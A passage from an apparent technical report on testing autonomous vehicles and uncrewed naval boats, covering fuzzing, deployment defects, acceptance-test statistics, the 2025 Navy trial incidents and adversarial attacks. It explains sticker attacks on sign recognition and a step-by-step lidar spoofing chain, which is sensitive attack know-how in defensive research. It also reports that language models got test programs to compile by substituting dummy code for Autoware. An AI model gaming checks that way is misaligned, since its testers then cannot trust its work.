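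PlanFuzz found nine flaws in Apollo and Autoware. It found the one involving the boxes in 165 seconds on average, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine in 24 hours. The comparison is biased towards PlanFuzz because every run started from a scene in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. Even so, a fuzzer needs a rule about driving to detect that stopping for these boxes is wrong.

### Flaws between modules

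*DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a fuzzer that runs all of Autoware in a simulator, so it can also catch flaws that depend on two modules. It found 17 previously unknown bugs: one in sensing, six in perception, eight in planning and two in the part that carries out the plan.

In one of these bugs, perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner used this distance without accounting for the car's size. On a bend, the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle. Either module could have accounted for the size, and the programmers of each could reasonably have assumed that the other did. A test of perception alone would pass if the test also measured from the centre.

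Failures can also occur when identifiers don't match between modules. *Txt2Sce* (2025) traces a failure in Autoware that occurs when the car starts in the opposite lane. The global planner, which chooses the overall route, produces several paths whose identification numbers no longer match those in the local planner. The software gets stuck and the car never sets off.

To find the layer at fault, *DriveFuzz* replayed the recorded messages and checked in turn whether the sensors, perception, planning and control had worked correctly. Sometimes they all had. In one such crash, Autoware was correctly steering further and further left, but the simulator was not applying its commands properly.

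### From the trained model to the deployed one

Engineers usually train and test a network on large servers, then convert it to run on the car's computer. Several kinds of defect can enter on the way, even if the original network is excellent:

- Conversion software translates the network into instructions for a different processor. The two versions may handle a step slightly differently, such as resizing an image or filling in its edges, and this can move a detected object by a few pixels.
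- Engineers often reduce numerical precision from 32 bits to 8 to save time and memory. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If these run from −6.4 to 6.4, they are about 0.05 apart, and smaller differences disappear. Engineers choose the range by running sample images, so if every sample shows daylight, headlights at night may produce values beyond the range, which the software then cuts off.
- Preprocessing code resizes each image and rescales its pixel values before the network receives them. The car's code must do this in the same way as the training code.
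- Timing can make a correct output useless. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 2 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

A single pixel can show a preprocessing mismatch. Suppose a pixel in the red lamp of a traffic light has red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50. The training code divides each value by 255, subtracts 0.5 and divides the result by 0.25, so the red value becomes (200/255 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.14.

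| Preprocessing | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1.14 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Car's code with the colours in reverse order | −1.22 | −1.22 | 1.14 |
| Car's code without the division by 255 | 798 | 198 | 198 |

Leaving out the division would probably ruin the output for every image, so someone would notice on the first drive. Reversing the colour channels is more dangerous, and it is an easy mistake to make because some image libraries store blue first. It turns the red lamp blue but leaves grey pixels unchanged, since their three values are equal. Roads and many vehicles are mostly grey, so the car might detect obstacles almost normally and still misread traffic lights.

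An accuracy test on the model alone can't reveal this defect, however many images it includes, because it uses the training code's preprocessing. Engineers need to run the same recorded images through both the training code and the car's code, then compare the model's inputs first and its outputs second. This requires no labels, so any road footage will do. If the model's precision has been reduced for the car, the outputs will never match exactly, so engineers have to decide how much difference to accept. Checking whether any pedestrian is missing from the object list is better than relying on an average difference, which could hide a few serious misses.

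Accuracy tests also miss timing defects, because they don't check whether an image is out of date when the system uses it. Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_arbiter* documents a program that combines traffic-light signals from the car's camera with signals from outside, such as radio messages from the lights themselves. Chen, Huai and colleagues describe a one-line bug in code that handles these two kinds of signal. When the last camera message was too old, the code should have deleted the camera's signals, but it deleted the external ones instead. The planner could then have received an outdated colour instead of the current one, even if the network had classified the camera image correctly.

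Neither bug study has a separate category for conversion or preprocessing defects, so neither gives an estimate of how common these defects are.

### Vulnerable packages

Driving programs also include packages, which are ready-made software that other people maintain. A vulnerable package usually contains an unintentional mistake, unlike a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model. Public databases list many of these mistakes. A software bill of materials records each package in a program and its version, so that a scanner can look them up in those databases.

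In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Haque, Erfan and colleagues scanned Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core, which is only part of Autoware. The table gives the results from Semgrep, one of the tools they used.

| | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages checked | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |
| Warnings about packages | 91 | 1 | 0 |
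| Package warnings marked "reachable" | Some, but no count given | 1 | 0 |
| Warnings about the project's own code | 71 | 57 | 7 |

"Reachable" here means that the project actively uses the package, not that an attacker can get harmful data to the vulnerable part. The study did not run the software or attempt any attacks, so it did not prove that an attacker could reach any of the vulnerabilities. Autoware Core's clean result is almost meaningless because Semgrep found no packages to check. Several of Apollo's most serious warnings concern JavaScript packages, which are more likely to belong to a browser display or developers' tools than to the code that steers the car, though an attacker might still use them as a way in.

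The number of warnings also depends heavily on the tool, so totals are a poor basis for comparing projects. Two simpler scanners produced 2,249 warnings about the three projects' own code, while Semgrep produced 135. The scans of the projects' own code covered only C, C++ and Python, at one point in time, and Haque and colleagues acknowledge that such tools raise false alarms and miss real flaws.

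### An attempt to confirm the warnings

An overlapping team at the University of Alabama then tried to find out which suspected weaknesses in Autoware an attacker could exploit. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on 185 Autoware packages and selected 740 places where outside data might influence a safety-relevant decision. They assumed an attacker who can send false messages to the car's software but can't touch the vehicle or its sensors.

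To confirm a weakness, someone has to write a small test program that calls the suspicious code with fuzzed inputs. The team had two language models write these programs, each once with the static analysis results and once without.

| Stage | Test programs |
|---|---|
| Written by the language models | 2,960 |
| Compiled at the first attempt | 701 |
| Compiled after up to three rounds of repair | 1,575 |
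| Linked into a working program and fuzzed | 652 |
| Crashed | 37 |
| Crashed in Autoware's own code | 0 |

The better model often got a test to compile by replacing missing parts of Autoware with dummy code. Such a test no longer tested Autoware, and all 37 crashes occurred in this dummy code. The study therefore confirmed none of the 740 places as reachable and exploitable, but the team emphasises that it didn't rule out many of them either.

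Each test that ran had 60 seconds of fuzzing instead of the planned 600, and the static analysis traced connections between packages only roughly. Both language models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. A stronger model might well connect the tests to the real code, so the result is weak evidence of what automated testing can achieve in general.

The static analysis found 2,274 places where Autoware checks its data. Of these, 1,789 test whether a value is within a range or threshold, while only 22 test for a timeout or outdated data and six for invalid numbers. These figures don't prove that checks are missing, because one well-placed check can protect many modules, but the handling of old messages looks like a good place for a human reviewer to start.

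### Choosing checks for code and integration

In the map by Ellis and colleagues, software testing does not start until acquisition. This is later than necessary for code, because developers can run most of these tests whenever they change a file.

| Method | Flaws it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Memory errors, missing checks, unsafe handling of outside data | Can't usually tell whether a valid-looking rule, such as the 0.4-metre margin, is sensible |
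| Fuzzing | Crashes, and bad decisions in unusual situations | Needs a definition of misbehaviour and a test that runs the real code |
| Interface tests | Mismatched units, reference points, labels, colour order and message times | Can't check an assumption that nobody has written down |
| Software bill of materials | Packages with known vulnerabilities | Can't reveal unknown vulnerabilities or flaws in the project's own code |

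Interface tests deserve more attention than they usually get, because they take little effort and cover most of the defects introduced between training a model and deploying it. For each value that passes between two modules, developers write down its unit, reference point and maximum age, and a program checks recorded messages against the list. Writing down that the obstacle distance is measured from the centre of the car might have prompted someone to ask whether the code accounted for the distance from the centre to the bumper.

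Package scans need repeating even if nobody changes the software, because a package that passed one scan can fail the next if someone has since discovered a vulnerability in it.

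## Acceptance testing: uncrewed vessels for the US Navy

A navy that buys an uncrewed boat may receive a finished program whose workings the supplier keeps secret, whereas anyone can read Apollo's code. The navy can then only do black-box testing, on the boat or a simulation of it, which makes it hard to tell which part caused a failure.

*Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives the example of a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a threat. The sensors may have missed the threat, or the software may have misidentified it, classified it as unimportant or chosen not to report it. Testers need records from inside the software to tell these causes apart, but a supplier may see a request for them as an attempt to obtain its trade secrets.

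Choosing the tests is also harder than for ordinary equipment. Engineers can't test a car tyre on every combination of surface, temperature and moisture, but they know which factors matter and can expect grip to change smoothly between the combinations they try. They can therefore predict the rest from a few well-chosen tests. With an autonomous system, a slight change in the surroundings can switch the software from one decision to another, and nobody knows in advance which changes will do this. A buyer with only a few days at sea needs to find them before the sea trials start.

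### Searching for the edge of failure

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), looks for them in simulation. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of the tool on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a goal on the far side of a 2-kilometre area and then get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide. If the software estimated that the battery wouldn't last, the vehicle abandoned the goal and headed for the recovery point.

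1. The tester chooses which settings to vary. Here they were the east and north positions of each obstacle, six numbers in all. They could also include currents, mission rules or the quality of the sensors.
2. The tester defines a score. This vehicle earned one pass for reaching the goal and another for reaching the recovery point, so one that turned back early could fail its mission and still be safe.
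3. RAPT simulates some missions and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the score for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. RAPT picks new settings where the predicted score changes steeply and the prediction is uncertain. Steepness draws the search towards the edge of failure, and uncertainty stops it from lingering at an edge it has already explored. It simulates these missions, updates the model and repeats the step.
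5. When the simulation budget runs out, RAPT groups missions with similar outcomes and looks for neighbours in different groups. The tester receives these near-identical missions with different results as candidates for live trials.

Exhaustive testing is infeasible even for this simple mission. Moving each obstacle in 100-metre steps would give about 20⁶, or 64 million, arrangements. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need more than 120 years to run them all.

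*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example of the pairs of test runs the tool looks for. With one coordinate of an obstacle at 0.80, the vehicle collided. At 0.79, it had room to avoid the obstacle but calculated that the detour would take too much fuel, and turned back. Such a pair is more useful for diagnosis than two unrelated failures because only one thing changed.

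The 2017 team tested the search on mathematical functions whose edges they already knew. On a function with sharp edges, the search covered nearly all of them with fewer than half as many samples as a standard method that spreads its samples out. It needed far more samples when a third input was added, so it reduces the problem of too many combinations but doesn't remove it. The team also deliberately made the vehicle's software naive so that the tool would have some edges to find. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but not how many such edges a commercial product has.

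In real water, the edges between outcomes blur because the same scenario can end differently from run to run. The 2019 study added varying currents and drift in the navigation system, then ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the first run succeeded completely, the second was safe but failed its mission, and the third completed the mission but broke a safety rule. The software planned the vehicle's path without allowing for errors in its estimated position, so the vehicle sometimes strayed into a forbidden area that its sonar couldn't detect. A buyer who saw a single live trial of that scenario could have reached any of three conclusions. Blurring also makes RAPT's search less effective. On simplified models of the vehicle, its advantage over evenly spread samples shrank as the uncertain region widened, and eventually disappeared.

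*Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* describes the same combination of adaptive search and grouping for a surface vessel with black-box software. COLREGS are the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The paper concludes that conventional tests are incomplete for evaluating the full range of the vessel's behaviour. Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, used a similar method on a new path planner from the same thesis and found several types of failure that even the planner's designer had not foreseen, which is good evidence for searching. There appears to be no public account of whether the Navy searched this way before its 2025 trials.

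### What went wrong in the 2025 trials

In 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. Two years later, Navy tests of small uncrewed boats went wrong at least three times.

In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and stopped. Personnel worked through the night and towed them ashore until 9 a.m. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the US company Anduril. The blog post *Law in Action's When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from the Wall Street Journal.

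On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel built by BlackSea Technologies out of a Californian harbour, as DefenseScoop first reported. The vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention, according to a Reuters report by Jeans. In July, another uncrewed boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second uncrewed boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. One came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic.

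| Incident | Attributed to software | Attributed to configuration | Attributed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, boats stop | A fault, since fixed, according to Anduril | Four sailors wanted the software configuration corrected and vetted immediately | The sailors complained of safety violations and of misguidance by Anduril |
| June, support boat capsizes | Poor communication between onboard systems and outside autonomy software | The autonomy was supposed to be off | Human error, with no details |
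| July, collision | The same communication problem | Nothing reported | Human error, with no details |

The evidence behind the table is thin. For June and July, the explanation that blames software and human error comes from one anonymous person, whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge. The detail about the autonomy mode comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. According to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), the tow began with the boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off.

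The Navy and Anduril added little in their replies. The Navy said that it had handled the May exercise safely, although the four sailors had warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the configuration. *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, by Chomsky, covers a statement in which the company acknowledged that crews once had to tow several boats to shore, apparently in the same event. Anduril argued that exercises joining systems built on different assumptions are the right place to find such problems.

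The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on the June and July incidents. After the incidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so it is poor evidence that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

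No public investigation appears to give the boats' logs, software versions or settings, so outsiders cannot tell where the June flaw entered. Someone may have left the autonomy switched on that day, which would be a fault in operation. A coding mistake may have kept the "off" setting from taking effect. Or the boat's own controls and the outside software may have defined "off" differently, which would be an integration defect. Engineers could have checked for the last two early and inexpensively by tying the boat to a dock, switching the autonomy off, sending every command the boat could receive and watching whether the engine responded.

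A RAPT search might well have missed all this, because a simulator that replaces the boat with a mathematical model also removes the connection between the real boat and the outside software. Someone has to test the real parts together, preferably before a person is in a small boat roped to the vessel.

Testing exposed all three problems, so Anduril has a point that the trials worked in one sense. The public record doesn't show whether earlier checks ashore had missed the flaws.

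### How many missions would be enough?

Suppose a buyer simply sends a boat on mission after mission and waits for it to fail. The formula is the same as for a rare backdoor trigger, with missions in place of test images, and it assumes that each mission is independent of the others. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the buyer needs so many clean missions that a boat with exactly that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of completing them all:

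0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 missions without a failure. If each lasts four hours, one boat would have to run day and night for about 500 days. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 missions. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the supplier changes the software.

More realistic trials prove much less. Thirty missions without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, and a boat that fails on average once in 50 missions has a 55% chance of passing such a trial. The trial may also amount to fewer than 30 independent missions, because runs over the same course on the same afternoon share the same weather.

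A rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high for the worst outcomes. Tate and Sparrow argue that a programme will need evidence that catastrophic risks it hasn't identified are extremely rare. By the same formula, showing a rate of no more than one in a million would take about three million clean missions.

Testers can simulate thousands of missions, but the failure rate in simulation may differ from the rate at sea. If they use a search designed to find failures, they must also correct for its overrepresentation of difficult situations. Suppose half of the simulated missions pass through a narrow channel, where the boat fails 20% of the time, and it never fails elsewhere. Then 10% of the simulated missions would fail. If only one real mission in 100 uses such a channel, the failure rate in service would be 0.2%. Testers can make this correction only if they know how often each situation will occur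 in service.

In a war, they can't know, because an enemy who finds the one situation that stops the boat can recreate it in every encounter, much as an attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that tests never contain. The 2,995 missions would then fairly measure the boat's peacetime reliability but give almost no indication of how it performs against an opponent who has studied it.

### When the test itself is defective

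All of this assumes that the test is sound. A test range can be unrepresentative because it lies in sheltered water or because the tester has set the wrong limits. If the settings cap wave height at one metre, even the best search will not test the vessel in two-metre waves.

Pass criteria are especially hard to define at sea. *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation* (Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov) explains that the collision rules are deliberately vague to leave room for a captain's common sense. The rules can also conflict. If three vessels approach the same point from evenly spaced directions, each has to give way to the one on its right while holding its course for the one on its left.

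Their alternative is to score how far a vessel reduces the risk of collision and how early it acts:

*S* = *J*ₘ × [1 + *α*(2*J*꜀ − 1)(1 − *J*ₘ)]

*J*ₘ is higher when the greatest risk during the encounter is low, *J*꜀ is higher when the risk doesn't stay near its peak for long, and *α* sets how much the duration counts. One planning method in the three-vessel test had a *J*ₘ of 0.62 and a *J*꜀ of 0.95. It scored 0.78 overall with the team's choice of 0.75 for *α*, but would have scored 0.62 with *α* at zero. With a pass mark of 0.7, the same manoeuvre would pass or fail depending on the value of *α*, which the team chose by experiment.

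The score is still useful for comparing two vessels, which is how the team recommends using it. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* presents another scoring method and leaves the threshold for "safe to operate" to future research. Until someone settles that threshold, buyers have to choose and justify their own. They also need a mission score, because a vessel can avoid collisions by staying in harbour.

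Acceptance tests lose their value if they leak. A supplier who knows the scenarios can tune the boat to them, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and recordings from one trial can end up in the training data for the next version. Allowing repeated attempts also weakens a test. If a flawed boat has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt and the supplier may try ten times, the boat has an 89% chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The buyer should keep some scenarios secret and generate new ones for each attempt.

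Buyers may also want to know whether a set of tests is thorough enough. Neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate, is not sufficient to show this. Suppose a network has two units, and one test activates the first while another activates the second. Coverage is 100%, but if the network goes wrong only when both units are active together, neither test will reveal it. A network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off combinations. The tester can also raise coverage without adding a test, by lowering the threshold at which a unit counts as active. A buyer with only black-box access can't calculate coverage at all.

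### Guidance and assurance plans

Recent US defence guidance treats testing as continuing after purchase. Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift* describes a Pentagon guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, which recommends practices for every step from test strategy to reporting. It also describes a separate July 2025 guide on managing cybersecurity risks until a system's disposal. According to the magazine, suppliers must now prove that their systems will work "without question, in every scenario". No amount of testing could prove that, because nobody can test AI exhaustively under every condition, as Scott Sanders of the vehicle-autonomy company Forterra acknowledges in the same article.

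A 2025 proposal sets a more sensible standard. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, who work for the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and APL, ask for "sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. Their framework has three main elements:

- An assurance claim is a statement about the system that the people who depend on it need to be able to trust.
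- An assurance case argues from evidence that the claim is true, like the safety case in AMLAS.
- An assurance plan sets out how the programme will build the case and keep it valid throughout the system's life.

For the boat in the June accident, one claim might be that the engine never drives the boat while it is under tow. The case would include the results of the dockside test and an analysis of every route by which a command can reach the engine. The plan would require the crew to check the settings before each tow and engineers to repeat the test after each software change. These steps are not technically difficult, but they require someone to write down what "autonomy off" means and to take responsibility for checking it.

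Kapusta and colleagues also want to connect reviews that usually happen separately. In one of their examples, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses but don't try altered sensor inputs, while a safety board approves a robot's mechanics without considering what such inputs could make it do. The robot passes both reviews, but altered inputs could still make it behave dangerously.

The framework defines "assured" as a state in which the relevant people have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. This is a weak point, because a persuasive document could win their confidence and acceptance even if its evidence is poor. The group expects clear requirements and approval points to get systems into service faster, but templates and worked examples are still to come.

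### Speed against further testing

Testing takes time, and the delay is itself a risk because a boat still in testing when a conflict starts is of no use. Jeans reports that Ukraine's drone boats, which are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. American commanders want autonomous swarms that could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait.

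Some flaws appear only in use. According to Anduril, its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. The company redesigned Ghost after feedback from Ukraine. More months on an American test range might not have revealed the same problems. Anduril cites the view that "an 85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. The Pentagon's research and engineering office has a similar policy for commercial uncrewed boats. Johns Hopkins APL's *Rapidly Fielding Autonomous Systems at Sea* (2024) describes this policy as "buy, try, decide".

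The 85% figure doesn't describe what happens the rest of the time. A boat might stop and wait for a tow, which wastes a night, or accelerate while attached to a crewed boat, which can kill someone. Fast purchasing also increases the number of boats that share a flaw. The Navy has committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month in 2025, so each month that a flaw goes unnoticed can add dozens more boats to fix.

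Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that companies that disrupt an industry get bad publicity. That may be true, but it doesn't address the four sailors' concerns about the configuration of boats they had to work beside.

The Navy could address much of their concern without giving up speed. A few behaviours protect the people nearby: the boat stays off when switched off, stops on command, and does something safe when it loses contact. These involve far fewer settings than a whole mission, so engineers could probably test them thoroughly in days or weeks, and should do so before any live trial with crewed boats. Tests are poor at predicting how well the boat will navigate through an enemy's jamming, so the Navy may learn more about that by putting a few boats to sea early and holding back large orders until it has seen the results.

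## Operation: attacks on traffic-sign recognition and sensors

Some attacks begin only after a vehicle has passed its acceptance tests and entered service. In an evasion attack, someone might put stickers on a road sign so that an untampered model misreads it. Attackers can also spoof a sensor by sending it false signals.

Both kinds of attack often succeed against a single component in a laboratory, but much less often against a whole vehicle, where other components may correct the error before it affects the steering or brakes.

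### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports an influential early experiment. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern that could pass for graffiti, to make a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 mph and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

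| Classifier | Photographs misread as the chosen speed limit | Video frames misread |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained mostly on German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The conditions favoured the attack because the group had built both classifiers, knew their parameters and cropped each image by hand around the sign. When they cropped the images more randomly, the attack's average success rates fell to 70% and 60%.

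A moving car needs an object detector to find signs in the whole scene, because its camera images aren't already cropped to the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several studies in which adversarial signs posed no danger to detectors, which are more common in autonomous vehicles than classifiers alone. However, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their attack did work on a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then described the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign classifier, without access to its internal workings. The attack did not show how many other cars had the same weakness.

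### Evasion in symbols

Suppose a model *f* assigns a label to an image *x* whose correct label is *y*, and *J* is the loss that training reduces. An evasion attacker changes the image to make *J* large:

maximise *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *δ* is the change to the image, ‖*δ*‖ is its size and *ε* is the largest size allowed. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of something else. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, *y*\*, instead minimises *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*\*).

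This formula describes an attacker who can edit the camera's image directly, which a person with stickers can't do. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the image and its angle to the camera changes. Its brightness depends on the sun and weather. A printer reproduces colours imperfectly, a camera may not register a very faint change, and the attacker can't choose the background.

A physical attack therefore needs one change that works across many views:

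maximise the average over views *v* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵥ + *T*ᵥ(*M* · *δ*)), *y*)

The mask *M* confines the change to certain patches of the sign, and *T*ᵥ rotates and resizes the patches to match view *v*. Eykholt and colleagues used a version of this formula that targets a chosen wrong label and penalises colours that printers can't reproduce.

Averaging can work against the attacker, because a pattern with a high average success rate can still fail at one range of distances, which may give the car enough time to detect the sign.

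### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the first large test on commercial cars. They tested four of the following five models but don't reveal which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave five pairings of car and sign.

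The cars' software is secret, so the group designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings made 30 combinations, and the group tested each one in three drives at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

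Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacks were not designed for. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time.

The low average is not very reassuring. An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, other cars of the vulnerable model probably run the same software, so an attacker who finds a pattern that works can reuse it. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this extrapolates from four models to every car sold by five brands. Their test also measured what the car displayed, not whether it stopped.

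### How memory changes the odds

To find out why so many attacks failed, the group showed a sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute before driving past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory in every trial, whereas ordinary object tracking typically discards an object within three seconds.

If a car has this kind of memory, an attack that hides a sign must succeed every time the car has a chance to register it. An attack that makes the car detect a non-existent sign needs to succeed only once. If the car has *m* independent chances and the attack succeeds on each with probability *p*, then:

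- the chance of hiding a real sign is *p*^*m*;
- the chance of making a false sign appear is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

With *p* at 50% and five chances, these are 3.1% and 96.9%.

The group applied a more detailed version of this formula to attacks in which the attacker knows the detector's parameters. SIB and FTE are the two later attacks from the car tests.

| Hiding attack | Average success on single images | Estimated success against a system with memory |
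|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For the version of SIB that creates a false sign, the estimate with memory was 87.6%.

Memory can't fully explain the results on real cars. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors must have mattered too.

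The low speed may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Suppose the car needs one second to register a sign, and the stickers hide it with a probability of 80% in each second. The chance of hiding it throughout is 0.8²², or less than 1%, at the lower speed and 0.8⁴, or about 41%, at the higher one. (The seconds are not really independent, since a pattern that works in one will often work in the next, so both figures are probably too low.)

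### Why a missed detection may not matter

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by an overlapping team, tested whether detection errors would make a car run the stop sign. The team filmed altered signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot.

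None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most successful attack had a 71.2% success rate when tested on its detector alone.

That 71.2% is misleading even as a measure of the detector. In the published detection rates, this detector never found a clean sign more than 20 metres away. Averaged over the same nine distance ranges, it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. An evaluation of an attack should subtract the misses that occur without it.

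Timing explains another of the failed attacks. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of images. The tracker had therefore recorded the sign before the car needed to brake, and hiding it after that would have had little effect.

The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size at each distance, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points in simulation. The earlier failures did not show that the driving system was secure, because the attackers had optimised for single images instead of the car's behaviour. However, the simulated car had only ordinary tracking, so the improved attacks might do worse against a car that keeps detected signs in memory for a minute.

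### False signals to the sensors

Spoofing acts directly on the sensors, so it can make a system detect objects that aren't there or miss ones that are, without anyone altering a sign. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, drones and ground robots.

| Sensor | Possible effect of a false signal | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
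| Camera | Strong or projected light distorts the scene or adds objects | The effect depends on lighting, distance and angle |
| Lidar | Laser pulses create false objects or mask real ones | Nearby objects need many accurately placed points |
| Radar | Imitation signals create, move or hide objects | Signals weaken with distance |
| Satellite positioning | Forged signals shift the vehicle's estimated position | Precision is often only to within metres, and other sensors may disagree |
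| Motion sensors | Sound or electromagnetic interference imitates movement | The source has to be close and well aligned |

Many vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors so that one can correct another. Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with fusion. The published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these attacks would work on vehicles that use fusion.

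### From a laser pulse to the brakes

Zhang and colleagues draw an error propagation graph to show what a successful attack requires. Each point on the graph is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow gives a condition that must hold for the error to spread.

One of their graphs concerns an attacker who wants a car to brake for a vehicle that isn't there.

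1. The attacker's laser adds false points to the lidar reading. The sensor has to accept the pulses as its own reflections, which newer lidars make harder by varying the timing of their pulses.
2. The lidar's object detector reports a vehicle. The false points have to resemble one closely enough.
3. Fusion keeps the false vehicle even though the camera shows an empty road. This happens only if the lidar outweighs the camera.
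4. The tracker treats the reports as one moving vehicle. They have to persist over several readings and change position over time, but the tracker can fill small gaps.
5. The prediction module extends the false vehicle's movement into the car's path. It needs a continuous track to do so.
6. The planner brakes hard, provided that the predicted conflict is close and the traffic situation calls for braking.

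An attacker could skip the tracking and prediction steps by placing the false vehicle directly in front of the car, but spoofing an object within about 5 metres is difficult with modern sensors. An attack that uses tracking and prediction can start the false vehicle farther away, because the car then predicts a close conflict with the distant object. Tracking and prediction can therefore make a sustained false signal more dangerous, even though they help a car cope with brief random errors.

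Details of the software can stop an attack from carrying through detection and tracking to prediction. Apollo smooths an object's path before prediction and may make no prediction if the object barely moves. A laboratory system that simply connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor would lack these safeguards and could make an attack look more effective than it is.

The group also used recorded driving data to test a new attack, which changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started again, and the new track was too short for a prediction. Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in much the same way, with no attacker involved. Keeping an object's history when its classification changes would have removed both the accidental fault and the vulnerability.

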